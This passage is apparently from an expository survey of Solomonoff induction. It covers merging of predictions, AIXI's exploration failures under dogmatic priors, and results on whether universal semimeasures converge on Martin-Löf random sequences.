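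We still need to show that D goes to 0. The expected total divergence is finite, so the part after step n goes to 0 as n grows. D never rises on average from one step to the next, so the probability that it exceeds a level δ at any time after step n is at most 1/δ times its expectation at step n. This bound goes to 0 for every δ, so D goes to 0 almost surely. The argument works for the normalised predictor, and also for M if we count "the output stops here" as an extra outcome.

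Merging only weakly constrains M's predictions after an unlikely event. If the total variation distance is ε and an event has a true probability of p, the two distributions' conditional probabilities given that event differ by at most 2ε/p. With ε = 0.001 and p = ½, that bound is 0.004. With p = 0.0001 it is 20, which is no constraint because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If the source with the rare 1s has printed a million zeros, merging guarantees that M assigns a low probability to a 1, but it doesn't determine what M would predict after a 1.

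### Histories that parted from the real one

Under two hypotheses, A and B, the first bit is a fair coin toss. If it is a 1, all later bits are also fair coin tosses under both hypotheses. If it is a 0, all later bits are 0 under A and 1 under B. A mixture gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, and the first bit turns out to be a 1.

Data shift the weights only if the two hypotheses give the data different probabilities. A and B give the same probability to every string that starts with a 1, so their weights stay at 9 to 1 however much data arrives. The mixture's probability that a second 0 would have followed a first 0 therefore stays at 0.9. If B is the true source, that 0.9 is badly wrong, even though all the mixture's predictions about the actual bits are exactly right.

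Solomonoff's theorem covers sequences that start with a 0, but only for a predictor that sees them. If the first bit had been a 0, the second bit would have ruled out either A or B. M converges almost surely along whichever branch occurs, but the data from one branch may contain no information about the other.

With M, it is less obvious what a prediction for the other branch means. M's probability of a 1 after a single 0 is M(01)/M(0), which no data can change. To use the real data, we have to average the hypotheses' predictions for the other branch, using their current weights. Both methods give 0.9 in the example with A and B, but they can give different answers for M.

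Averaging with the current weights is not a way to learn about the other branch, because the observed bits can't change the relative weights of sources that differ only there. Suppose the first bit is a 1 and 70% of the next million bits are ones, in no particular order. The 0.7 coin then has far more weight than a fair coin, and it makes the same predictions after a first 0 as after a first 1. But M also contains a source that behaves like the 0.7 coin unless the first bit is a 0, in which case it prints only 0s. If this source's program is ten bits longer, its weight starts at 1/1024 of the coin's and stays at that ratio forever. The coin outweighs this source in M's predictions for the other branch only because its program is shorter, and a different reference machine could reverse that.

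Sterkenburg mentions a reading of Bayesian convergence as a result about opinions. On this reading, anyone who believes one of a mixture's hypotheses should be certain that the mixture's predictions will converge to that hypothesis's predictions. This applies to believers in A and believers in B. After a first 1, the two groups agree about every future event, but they never agree about what would have followed a 0. This disagreement has no consequences for people who only make predictions, because none of their later predictions depends on it.

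### When actions choose the history

It does matter for an agent, because the agent's actions help determine which history occurs. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, an agent chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know how its environment responds to actions, so it uses a mixture of possible environments. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses a universal mixture of all lower semicomputable environments and always takes an action with the highest expected value under that mixture.

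An environment and a policy together give a probability distribution over histories. If the true environment has weight w in the mixture, then for any fixed policy the mixture gives every event at least w times its true probability, so its distribution merges with the true one when the agent follows that policy. A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the true value and the mixture's estimate differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The estimated value of the policy the agent follows therefore converges almost surely to the true value, a result called on-policy convergence.

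Policies that the agent does not follow have no such guarantee. Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5. The first press of the right one fixes all rewards from then on, at 1 in a good environment and at 0 in a bad one. The mixture gives the good environment a weight of 0.1. Pressing the right button has an expected value of 0.1, while pressing the left one forever has a value of 0.5, so the agent presses left. The left button gives the same reward in both environments, so the weight of the good one stays at 0.1. If the environment is good, the agent's estimate of its own policy's value is exactly right, but the agent still misses half the available reward forever.

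Bayesian agents explore when they expect it to be worthwhile. If pressing the right button in the bad environment lost the agent only one reward, the agent could try it once and then return to the left button. With the same weights, trying it would be worthwhile for any agent that discounts rewards by less than about 11% per step.

### The dogmatic prior

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of weights can make AIXI follow almost any policy. The construction starts with a computable policy, such as "do nothing". Each environment gets a copy that behaves the same way while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The copy is also in AIXI's class, because a program can check whether the agent has deviated. A new mixture gives a total weight of ε to the original mixture and 1−ε to the copies, mixed in the same proportions,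 so every environment still has a positive weight.

While the agent follows the policy, each environment and its copy assign the same probabilities to everything that happens, so the original environments keep their share ε and the copies keep 1−ε. If the agent deviates, the copies give no reward and the original environments give at most 1, so deviating has an expected value of at most ε. Following the policy has the same value under the new mixture as under the original one. If ε is 0.01 and a policy of doing nothing has a value of 0.2 under the original mixture, then doing nothing is the only optimal action. The agent will deviate only if the reward it expects from the policy falls to almost nothing.

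That may never happen. Suppose doing nothing always gives a reward of 0.5, and any other action would bring a reward of 1 forever. Let w be the weight of this true environment in the original mixture. As long as the agent does nothing, the true environment assigns probability 1 to everything that happens, so its share of the original mixture never falls below w. The estimated value of doing nothing therefore never falls below w/2. If ε is smaller than w/2, the agent does nothing forever, because it expects ruin from any other action and never collects the evidence that would correct this.

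The same change of weights does a predictor little harm. The new mixture is at least ε times the old one, so the bound on the expected total divergence rises by at most ln(1/ε), or about 4.6 for ε = 0.01. The agent in the example, however, loses half the available reward at every step.

Leike's thesis concludes that being optimal under a mixture is a subjective standard. For any computable policy, however bad, there is a universal mixture whose optimal agent does almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment. An agent can also do badly when nobody chose the weights to make it fail. The example with two buttons needed no special construction, and the thesis cites Laurent Orseau's result that AIXI fails to approach the best possible value in some computable environments because it explores too little to correct its prior.

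### Beliefs about other agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem for agents that interact. An agent's observations never correct its false beliefs about histories that its policy doesn't produce, but the agent relies on those beliefs whenever it compares its policy with another.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found an exception in repeated games where every player sees all the others' actions and knows its own reward for every combination of actions. If each player gives positive weight to the policies the others actually follow, their play comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing its policy alone. Because the players already know the rewards, they can't falsely believe that some combination of actions would be ruinous.

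The players can still be wrong about how the others would respond to moves they never make. Suppose that two players receive 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and that a player who defects against a cooperator receives 3. A patient player cooperates if it believes that a single defection would make the other defect forever. The same play occurs in a Nash equilibrium between players who would retaliate. But if the other player would have gone on cooperating, the first could have received 3 in every round by defecting, and it never finds out. Meulemans and colleagues are right to treat these games as an exception, but the result guarantees only that the play looks like an equilibrium, not that each player does as well as it could against its actual opponents.

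### What exploration can recover

Some agents do learn about policies they do not follow. An information-seeking agent ignores rewards and chooses the actions from which it expects to learn the most about its environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites a result from Orseau and colleagues that this agent's estimates converge for other policies too.

The details of the goal matter, especially if the mixture is only a semimeasure. An entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose results are hard to predict using the mixture. In an example from the thesis, one action produces a result only 10% of the time, but that result reveals which of two equally likely environments the agent is in. Another action produces the same result half the time and otherwise produces nothing. Because the probabilities of the results sum to less than 1, the agent's formula gives the informative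 action 0.43 bits and the useless one 0.5, so the agent chooses the useless one. If we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, the values become 1 bit and 0.

Thompson sampling pursues reward but explores more than AIXI does. The agent picks an environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. The thesis proves that the value of this agent's policy converges to the best possible value. With the two buttons, the agent picks the good environment one time in ten, so it eventually presses the right button. If the environment is good, the agent receives a reward of 1 from then on.

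If the environment is bad, the agent receives 0 forever after pressing the right button. The convergence result still holds, because every policy is then worth 0 and the agent's is as good as any other. The result compares policies only from the current history onwards, so it doesn't count the 0.5 per step that the agent would have kept by never pressing the button.

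## Does convergence hold on every random sequence?

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence almost surely, but for a fair coin it does not guarantee that M's predictions converge to ½ on any particular sequence of tosses. Every infinite sequence has probability 0, because its first n bits have probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the theorem would still be true if M's predictions did not converge on it.

M can't converge on every sequence, since it fails on endless zeros, as we have seen. But endless zeros are as likely as any other sequence of tosses, so probability alone doesn't make them atypical. To ask whether M converges on every typical sequence, we first need a definition of "typical" that applies to single sequences.

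### Tests for randomness

The definition of a random sequence can't exclude every set of probability 0, since each sequence forms such a set on its own. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf proposed excluding only the sets that a program can describe through what is now called a Martin-Löf test. For a computable measure μ, such a test is a list of sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. A single program, given n, lists finite strings, and Uₙ contains every infinite sequence that begins with one of them. The μ-probability of Uₙ must be at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uₙ.

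For example, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) considers sequences with a 0 at every third position. Let Uₙ be the set of sequences that have a 0 at the first n of these positions. Under a fair coin, Uₙ has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so these sets form a valid test. The sequences that fail it are those with a 0 at every one of these positions.

A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every test. Each test excludes a set of probability 0, and there are only countably many tests, so the set of random sequences has probability 1. Random sequences obey the law of large numbers and the other standard laws of probability. A computable sequence is never random for a fair coin, because it fails the test in which Uₙ is the set of sequences that share its first n bits.

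In 1973 Levin gave an equivalent definition that uses M. A sequence is random for μ exactly when some constant c satisfies M(x) ≤ c·μ(x) for every initial segment x of the sequence.

If M(x)/μ(x) is unbounded along a sequence, then the sequence fails a test. As shown earlier, the μ-probability that this ratio ever exceeds 2ⁿ is at most 2⁻ⁿ. A program can list the strings where the ratio exceeds 2ⁿ, because M is approximable from below and μ is computable. The sets of sequences passing through these strings therefore form a test, which the original sequence fails. Conversely, suppose a sequence fails some test with sets U₁, U₂, …. Let ν(x) be the sum, over all n, of the μ-probability that a sequence begins with x and belongs to Uₙ. This is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, since the probabilities of the sets Uₙ sum to at most 1. For any k, all continuations of a long enough initial segment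 x lie in each of U₁, …, Uₖ, so ν(x) ≥ k·μ(x). Since M dominates ν, M(x)/μ(x) is also unbounded.

The ratio M(x)/μ(x) is the money a gambler has after the string x, apart from a constant factor. The gambler starts with one unit and always divides the money between the two possible next bits in proportion to M's predictions, at odds that are fair under μ. Levin's criterion therefore classes a sequence as random if the gambler's money stays bounded.

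The randomness deficiency of an infinite sequence is the least upper bound of the deficiencies log₂(M(x)/μ(x)) of its initial segments x. It is finite for random sequences and infinite for all others. If a hundred zeros precede a sequence that is random for a fair coin, the whole sequence is still random, but its deficiency is close to 100 or higher.

### A textbook theorem with a gap

There were good reasons to expect M to converge on every random sequence. The usual laws that hold with probability 1 also hold on all random sequences, and M can be used to define randomness. Dominance and Levin's criterion together imply that M(x)/μ(x) stays between two positive constants along any random sequence.

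The second edition of Li and Vitányi's standard textbook, *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, states as a theorem that the random sequences are exactly those on which the ratio of M's prediction to the true one goes to 1. The proof uses Rₙ, the value of M(x)/μ(x) after n bits. The ratio of the two predictions for bit n is Rₙ/Rₙ₋₁, which goes to 1 if Rₙ approaches a positive limit.

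But the proof infers that Rₙ has a limit from the fact that it is bounded, and a bounded quantity can oscillate between ½ and 1 forever. Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem does give a limit, but as Hutter points out, only with probability 1, so it doesn't settle whether convergence holds on every random sequence.

*An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (Hutter, 2003) drew attention to the gap and offered 128 euros for a solution. A companion paper, *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003), showed that no proof could rest on dominance alone. Such a proof would also work for other mixtures, with the mixture replacing M in Levin's criterion. The earlier mixture of two coins with biases ¼ and ¾ is a counterexample. On the data 010101…, the ratio of the mixture's probability to the ¼ coin's stays bounded,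 but the mixture's predictions don't converge to ¼. This doesn't settle the question for M, because 010101… is not Martin-Löf random for either coin.

The textbook's claim is also wrong in the other direction, since M can converge on sequences that are not random. Hutter and Muchnik prove that every universal semimeasure does this for some computable source. For example, suppose a source prints a 1 at step t with probability 1/(t+1), whatever came before. The source gives n zeros in a row a probability of 1/(n+1), while M's probability for them stays above a positive constant, so the all-zero sequence is not random for this source. M still converges on it, because both M and the source give the next 0 a probability that goes to 1.

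### Why the proof works for computable predictors

If the predictor is computable, the bound on its expected total error is enough to prove convergence on every random sequence. Let ρ be a computable measure that dominates μ with constant w, and let H be the total Hellinger distance between their predictions along a sequence. The expected value of H is at most ln(1/w), so the set Uₖ of sequences on which H exceeds 2ᵏ·ln(1/w) has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

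A program can list Uₖ because it can compute the distance at each step to any precision needed. The distances are never negative, so once the sum over the steps so far exceeds the limit, it stays above it and the program can list the string. The sets Uₖ therefore form a Martin-Löf test. Every random sequence passes it, so H is finite and the predictions converge. Hutter and Muchnik also give a bound for individual sequences, which is the bound on the expectation multiplied by 2ᵈ and by a constant that depends on μ and ρ, where d is the sequence's randomness deficiency.

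With M in place of ρ, the program can't compute the distances. M's prediction for a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x), and a program can only approximate both values from below. Suppose the current estimates are 0.09 for M(x1) and 0.10 for M(x), which gives a prediction of 0.9. If the estimate for M(x) later rises to 0.18 and the other stays the same, the prediction falls to 0.5, and for a fair coin the apparent error falls from 0.4 to 0. A program that had already listed the string because of this error could not remove it. If it listed every string with a large apparent error, it might list so many that the resulting sets could have a probability above 2⁻ᵏ.

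Betting also shows the difference. Suppose that ρ(x)/μ(x) falls below ½ and then rises above 1 infinitely often along some sequence. A gambler could bet according to ρ only during these rises, starting when the ratio is below ½ and stopping once it is above 1. Each rise would at least double the gambler's money, which would therefore grow without bound, so the sequence would not be random. This strategy requires knowing when the ratio is low. Miyabe, Nies and Zhang (2014), in *Using almost-everywhere theorems from analysis to study randomness*, point out that if the values can only be approximated from below, an apparent rise can disappear because the earlier, low value increases.

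Vladimir Vovk proved in 1987 that if a sequence is random for two computable semimeasures, the total Hellinger distance between their predictions along it is finite. Every sequence satisfies Levin's criterion with M as the source, because M(x)/M(x) is always 1, so Vovk's theorem would settle the question if M were computable. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando later showed in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) that, for computable measures, weak merging with a finite sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences characterises Martin-Löf randomness.

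### A random sequence built from M

In 2004, Hutter and Muchnik answered Hutter's question in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* by constructing a universal semimeasure that fails to converge on a random sequence. Their example uses a fair coin as the source.

They start with any universal semimeasure M and use it to define a sequence α, one bit at a time:

αₙ = 0 if M(α₁…αₙ₋₁0) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, and αₙ = 1 otherwise.

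For example, if M(0) is 0.45, then α₁ is 0. If M(0) is 0.55, then α₁ is 1, and M(1) is at most 0.45.

M never gives an initial segment of α a higher probability than a fair coin does. We prove this by induction. M gives the empty string at most 1. Let x be the first n−1 bits of α, and suppose M(x) ≤ 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. If αₙ is 0, then M(x0) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ by the definition of α. If αₙ is 1, then M(x0) > 2⁻ⁿ. Since M(x0) and M(x1) sum to at most M(x), which is at most 2·2⁻ⁿ, it follows that M(x1) < 2⁻ⁿ. By Levin's criterion with c = 1, α is therefore random for a fair coin, with deficiency at most 0.

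No program can compute α, but a program can approximate it. The program replaces M in the definition with its current estimates and recomputes the bits as the estimates rise. When the estimate of M(α₁…αₙ₋₁0) rises above 2⁻ⁿ, the n-th bit changes from 0 to 1 and the program has to recompute the later bits. The first bit to change always changes from 0 to 1, so the approximations only move later in dictionary order, where 0 comes before 1. Any sequence that comes before one of the approximations therefore also comes before α.

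### A universal semimeasure that fails on α

Next, let the semimeasure ν(x) be the probability that a fair coin produces a sequence that begins with x and comes before α in dictionary order. A program can approximate ν from below by counting the strings that come before its current approximation to α, because this count never decreases.

Suppose that the bits so far are x and that the next bit of α is 0. Every sequence that begins with x1 then comes after α, so ν(x1) is 0 and ν gives the next 0 a probability of 1. The true probability is ½. By itself, this proves nothing about universal semimeasures, since ν isn't universal. Hutter and Muchnik therefore mix it with M:

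M′(x) = (8/9)·ν(x) + (1/9)·M(x).

M′ is lower semicomputable, and it dominates everything M dominates because it is at least M/9. The smaller domination constant adds at most ½·ln 9, or about 1.1, to Solomonoff's bound on the expected total squared error. If M is a universal mixture, so is M′, because adding ν only increases the weight of one semimeasure in the sum. By the result of Wood and colleagues, M′ is then also the coin-flip construction for some universal machine, except for its value on the empty string.

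Now consider the steps at which α has a 0 followed by a 1. Let the 0 be bit n, and let x be the bits before it. All sequences that begin with x00 come before α, and they have probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, so ν(x) is at least ½·2⁻ⁿ. M(x) is at most 2·2⁻ⁿ, by the induction above. In M′(x), the part from ν is therefore at least (4/9)·2⁻ⁿ and the part from M is at most (2/9)·2⁻ⁿ. The whole of ν's part goes to x0, so

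M′(0|x) ≥ (4/9) / (4/9 + 2/9) = 2/3.

So M′ gives the bit that actually occurs a probability of at least 2/3, when the correct probability is 1/2. In a sequence that is random for a fair coin, a 0 is followed by a 1 at a quarter of all positions in the long run. The squared error at each of these steps is at least 1/36, so if the pair appears at its usual rate, the total over the first million steps would be around 7,000 or more. Even the average error doesn't go to 0. The same calculation works whenever M's share of the mixture is below 1/5.

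At other steps, M′ assigns too low a probability to the bit that occurs. If α continues with 1000 from step n, ν(x1) is at most ⅛·2⁻ⁿ and M(x1) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so M′(x1) is at most (2/9)·2⁻ⁿ. But ν(x) is at least 2⁻ⁿ, because every sequence that begins with x0 comes before α. M′ therefore assigns the 1 a probability of at most ¼. The pattern 1000 begins at one step in sixteen.

The example doesn't contradict Solomonoff's theorem, because a fair coin produces α with probability 0. It shows that "almost surely" in the theorem can't in general mean "on every Martin-Löf random sequence".

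### Bounded ratios and unstable predictions

The ratio of ν to the fair coin explains how this failure fits with Levin's criterion. When x is the first n bits of α, ν(x)/2⁻ⁿ is the probability that further coin tosses come before the rest of α in dictionary order. This probability equals the number whose binary digits after the point are the remaining bits of α. If the remaining bits are 0110…, for example, the ratio is between 0.375 and 0.4375.

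The ratio is therefore always between 0 and 1, but it can't converge. Each step removes the first digit, which doubles the ratio and then subtracts 1 if that digit was 1. Because α is random, every finite block of digits comes up infinitely often, so the ratio keeps returning to values near 0 and near 1.

The table shows six steps in a stretch of α with the bits 011010001011010. For illustration, we assume that M's own predictions are exactly right in this stretch and that M(x) stays at half the fair coin's probability of x.

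| Next bit of α | ν(x)/2⁻ⁿ before this bit | Probability ν gives this bit | Probability M′ gives this bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.79 |

For a fair coin, the probability that a predictor assigns to the bit that occurs is ½ times the new ratio divided by the old one, so it is exactly ½ only when the ratio doesn't change. A bounded ratio only prevents the predictor from gaining or losing without limit over the whole sequence. In the table, M′ does better than a fair coin on each 0 and worse on each 1, and these gains and losses can offset each other forever.

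A gambler can't exploit these swings by betting only when the ratio is low, because the ratio consists of the bits of α that are still to come. The estimates of ν approach the right value, but no program can determine when they are close to it.

Miyabe and colleagues describe the same construction with Chaitin's number Ω in place of α. Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts when its input is a series of coin flips. Its binary digits are random, and a program can approximate it from below. The corresponding ratio is at most 1 and diverges along Ω for the same reason.

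They also discuss a stronger kind of randomness, density randomness, that excludes such sequences. A set of sequences is effectively closed if a program can list strings whose continuations make up everything outside the set. A Martin-Löf random sequence is density random if, for every effectively closed set that contains it, the share of continuations of its first n bits that belong to the set goes to 1 as n grows. The sequence α fails this condition for the set that contains α and everything after it in dictionary order. The share of continuations in this set is 1 minus the ratio ν(x)/2⁻ⁿ, and that ratio keeps oscillating, so the share doesn't go to 1.

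In unpublished work from 2012, a group in Madison proved that a Martin-Löf random sequence is density random exactly when every lower semicomputable martingale converges along it. Here a martingale is the ratio of a semimeasure to the fair-coin measure, where the semimeasure, like ν, loses no probability after the start. Miyabe and colleagues published the proof with the group's permission. Density randomness is somewhat stricter than Martin-Löf randomness, but almost every sequence satisfies it, and it is enough to prevent failures like ν's. The theorem doesn't directly cover M, which loses probability at every string.

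### How small a change can cause failure

M′ must put at least four fifths of its weight on ν, but the journal version of Hutter and Muchnik includes a second proof in which an arbitrarily small addition is enough to make convergence fail.

It uses another semimeasure, q, defined by its ratio to the fair coin. For a string of even length, the ratio is 1 if the string is a prefix of one of the approximations to α, and 0 otherwise. For a string of odd length, the ratio is the average of the ratios for the two strings that are one bit longer. A program can approximate q from below because the set of approximations it has found can only grow as it runs.

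Along α, the ratio is 1 at every even length, since the approximations eventually agree with α on any initial segment. Suppose x is an initial segment of odd length and the next bit of α is 0. No approximation can begin with x1, because it would come after α. The ratio at x is therefore the average of 1 and 0, or ½, and it returns to 1 with the next bit. This drop to ½ happens at half of the even positions, or a quarter of all steps.

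Suppose M's predictions converge to ½ along α. Since the ratio of M to the fair coin is at most 1, its changes from one step to the next must then shrink towards 0. Now add q to M with a small weight γ, and divide by 1+γ to keep the total at most 1. M's changes eventually become too small to cancel q's jumps, so the new ratio keeps jumping too. The new semimeasure is universal, but its predictions don't converge to ½ along α. With γ = 0.01, its probability for the next bit is too high by about 0.0025 or more at infinitely many steps.

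Either M or a slightly altered version of M therefore fails to converge on α. The argument doesn't establish which, and the errors it guarantees are much smaller than those of M′. For small γ, the altered version gives every string nearly the same probability as M, in relative terms. So even if a universal semimeasure converged on all random sequences, others arbitrarily close to it would not. Hutter and Muchnik left open whether any universal semimeasure converges on all random sequences, and Lattimore and Hutter later took up the question for universal mixtures.

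### Sources other than a fair coin

Saarinen extends the argument from fair coins to every computable source whose probabilities for the next bit always stay between ε and 1−ε, for some fixed ε above 0. These sources include the 0.7 coin and the Markov chain for rainy and dry days. The natural way to adapt the construction is to compare M(α₁…αₙ₋₁0) with the source's probability for the same string instead of with 2⁻ⁿ.

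Whether convergence holds on every random sequence depends on the source. If a source puts all its probability on one computable sequence, that sequence is the only one random for it, and M converges on it.

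## Can another choice of predictor avoid the failure on random sequences?

Hutter and Muchnik built universal semimeasures that fail to converge on a Martin-Löf random sequence. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that every universal mixture M, whatever its weights, fails to converge to ½ on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. Changing the reference machine doesn't avoid the failure, because every coin-flip construction is also a universal mixture. The failure therefore gives no reason to prefer one machine over another.

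### Missing probability that never goes away

Lattimore and Hutter prove the easier of their two theorems using the sequence α from Hutter and Muchnik's construction. The n-th bit of α is 0 if M's value for the earlier bits followed by a 0 is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. The theorem is that M's values for the two possible next bits do not both converge to ½ along α. At every 0 in α, the sum of those two values is less than 1 by at least a fixed amount.

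A 1 at position n of a string is *justified* if M(y0) > 2⁻ⁿ, where y is the string of bits before that 1. Let σ(x) be M(x) if every 1 in x is justified, and 0 otherwise. This σ is a semimeasure, because it never exceeds M and, once a string contains an unjustified 1, σ is 0 on all its continuations. A program can approximate σ(x) from below by outputting 0 until its estimates of M show that every 1 in x is justified, then outputting its estimates of M(x). Its output never has to decrease, because the estimates of M only rise. The mixture M therefore includes σ with some weight v > 0.

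Every 1 in α is justified, so σ agrees with M on all initial segments of α. Now let x be the bits of α before a 0 at position n. A 1 at that position would not be justified, so σ(x1) is 0. The other semimeasures in the mixture can lose probability from one step to the next but never gain it, so M loses at least v times as much as σ does:

M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1) ≥ v · (σ(x) − σ(x0) − σ(x1)) = v · (M(x) − M(x0)) ≥ v · M(x1).

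Dividing by M(x) shows that the missing share is at least v · M(1|x). This can't become small. If the fair coin has weight u in the mixture, M(x1) is at least u · 2⁻ⁿ, and M(x) is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ because x is an initial segment of α. M(1|x) is therefore at least u/2, and at every 0 in α

M(0|x) + M(1|x) ≤ 1 − uv/2.

Half the bits of α are 0s in the long run, so the shortfall recurs forever and the two values can't both converge to ½. The guaranteed shortfall may be tiny, for example 2⁻⁶¹ if the coin has a 10-bit program and σ a 50-bit one. The shortfall doesn't go to 0 on α, but when a computable source generates the data, it has a finite expected total and almost surely goes to 0.

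### Errors on the bits that occur

This theorem leaves open whether M's probability for the bit that actually occurs converges to ½, with only its value for the other bit failing to converge to ½. Even then, the normalised predictor would fail at the 0s in α. Normalising divides M's value there by at most 1 − uv/2, so if M's value converged to ½, the normalised value would stay above ½ by a fixed amount.

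Lattimore and Hutter's harder theorem is about M itself. They prove that the probability M assigns to the bits that occur does not converge to ½ along the random sequence α. If it did, α could be compressed further than a random sequence can be.

The argument uses the semimeasure ν from the previous section, where ν(x) is the probability that a fair coin produces a sequence that begins with x and comes before α in dictionary order. ν gives every 1 in α a probability below ½, and below ⅓ if a 0 follows that 1. Removing half of ν's weight from M leaves a mixture N. Since M's predictions approach ½ and ν's predictions for the 1s are lower, removing part of ν raises the predicted probability of the 1s. In the limit, N gives each 1 in α a probability of at least ½, and it gives the last 1 in each block of 1s a probability that exceeds ½ by a fixed amount.

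Let R be the ratio of N's value to the fair coin's. Within a block of 1s, R hardly falls, and at the last 1 it jumps by at least a fixed factor. Along α, R stays between a positive constant and 1. Divide this range into finitely many bands that are narrow compared with the jump. Take the highest band in which R lies at the end of a non-negligible fraction of the blocks, and let c be its lower edge. In nearly all the blocks that end in this band, R is at most c before the last 1 and above c after it. So when R rises above c, the next bit is almost always a 0.

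These predictable 0s make α compressible. Rewrite each of them as a 1, so that the new sequence has more 1s than 0s. To recover α, a program has to tell the original 1s from the rewritten 0s, and it does so by running two searches at once:

- If the bit was a 1, the estimates of M eventually show that M(x0) is above 2⁻ⁿ.
- If the bit was a 0, the estimates of N eventually show that R is above c.

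A separate list marks the rare blocks in which both searches might succeed, and its cost per bit of α goes to 0.

Suppose a fifth of the blocks end in the chosen band. A quarter of all positions in α hold a 0 that ends a block of 1s, so the rewriting raises the share of 1s from 50% to 55%. A program can describe a million bits with 55% 1s using about 993,000 bits, and the reduction in length grows in proportion to the number of bits. This contradicts the randomness of α, because by Levin's criterion no program can describe the first n bits of a random sequence in fewer than n bits minus a constant.

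The journal version, *On Martin-Löf (non-)convergence of Solomonoff's universal mixture* (2015), adds that the errors are frequent. For some ε above 0, there is a fixed fraction such that, for infinitely many n, at least that fraction of the first n predictions are off by more than ε. The average error therefore does not go to 0. The result also holds for normalised mixtures, so rescaling does not avoid the failure.

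Both proofs need M to be a mixture. The proof about the missing probability splits M into vσ and a remainder that is itself a semimeasure, and the compression argument takes out part of ν in the same way. Dominance alone guarantees only that M is at least vσ, which does not make the remainder a semimeasure. Lattimore and Hutter therefore left open in 2013 whether some universal semimeasure that is not a mixture converges on every random sequence. Wood and colleagues gave an example of a universal semimeasure that is not a mixture, but it doesn't settle the question, because from the third bit on it makes the same predictions as the semimeasure it modifies.

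### Sources other than a fair coin

Saarinen also extends the easier theorem to his ε-bounded sources, whose next-bit probabilities always lie strictly between ε and 1 − ε. For every such computable source μ and every universal mixture M, there is a μ-random sequence on which M's values for the two possible next bits do not converge to the true probabilities. On the version of α adapted to μ, the missing share at each 0 is more than uvε, where u is now the weight of μ.

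Boundedness keeps this amount away from zero and guarantees that the sequence contains infinitely many 0s. If the sequence ended in an endless run of 1s, it would be computable and the source would give it probability 0, so it could not be random. Saarinen leaves open whether M also fails on the bits that occur when the source is not a fair coin, and suggests looking at all computable sources. M cannot fail for every one of them, though, because a deterministic source has only one random sequence and M converges on it.

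His extension of Hutter and Muchnik's result states that one universal semimeasure fails for every bounded source, but his proofs build a separate one for each source, which is a weaker result. The constructive proof also gives a lower bound on a ratio where it needs an upper bound. This is easy to fix, because boundedness keeps the ratio below 1/ε², so the argument works if M is given a small enough weight.

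### Stronger tests of randomness

One response to these results is to keep M and use a stricter definition of randomness. The program behind a Martin-Löf test lists strings. Suppose it could also find out, at any point, whether a given program halts. No real program can do this, but the definition of a test still makes sense. A sequence is 2-random if it passes every test of this stronger kind. As with the ordinary tests, the set of sequences that pass them all has probability 1.

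According to Lattimore and Hutter, Kenshi Miyabe proved in 2011 that every universal semimeasure converges on every 2-random sequence. The earlier proof for computable predictors failed for M only because a program can't determine how accurate its estimates of M are. A program that could look up whether any given program halts could determine this by checking whether a search for an estimate above a given number would ever succeed. The rest of the proof then works for M and every computable source, with 2-random sequences in place of Martin-Löf random ones.

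The sequence α is not 2-random. Each of its bits depends on whether some value of M exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, which is a halting question. A program given the answers to these questions can compute all of α, so α fails one of the stronger tests, just as a computable sequence fails an ordinary one.

Weak 2-randomness lies between the two definitions. Its tests use ordinary programs, but the probabilities of the sets Uₙ can go to 0 at any speed and don't have to stay below 2⁻ⁿ. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether some universal semimeasure converges on every sequence in a class such as the weakly 2-random ones. Their counterexample can't settle this, because α is not weakly 2-random. Let Uₙ contain every sequence that shares its first n bits with the n-th or any later approximation to α. These sets shrink as n grows, and α is the only sequence in all of them because the approximations settle on α. Their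 probabilities therefore go to 0.

Convergence doesn't require randomness either. Lattimore and Hutter show that all universal semimeasures converge to ½ on some sequence that is not random for a fair coin. They use a source that prints a 1 at step t with probability ½ + 1/(2√t), which is 0.55 at step 100 and 0.505 at step 10,000. By Solomonoff's theorem, M's predictions almost surely approach these probabilities, which go to ½. There are only countably many universal semimeasures, so with probability 1 they all converge to ½ on the same sequence.

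The sequences from this source nevertheless contain too many 1s for a fair coin. A million steps yield about 501,000 1s on average, while a fair coin yields 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500. If a gambler bets at fair odds according to the source's probabilities, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows on average like ½ · ln n, and almost surely without limit. By Levin's criterion, the sequence is then not random for a fair coin. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that an elegant description of the sequences on which M converges is unlikely.

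### Predictors that succeed on every random sequence

The other response is to give up universality. Hutter and Muchnik constructed two predictors, D and W, that converge to the true probabilities on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable source.

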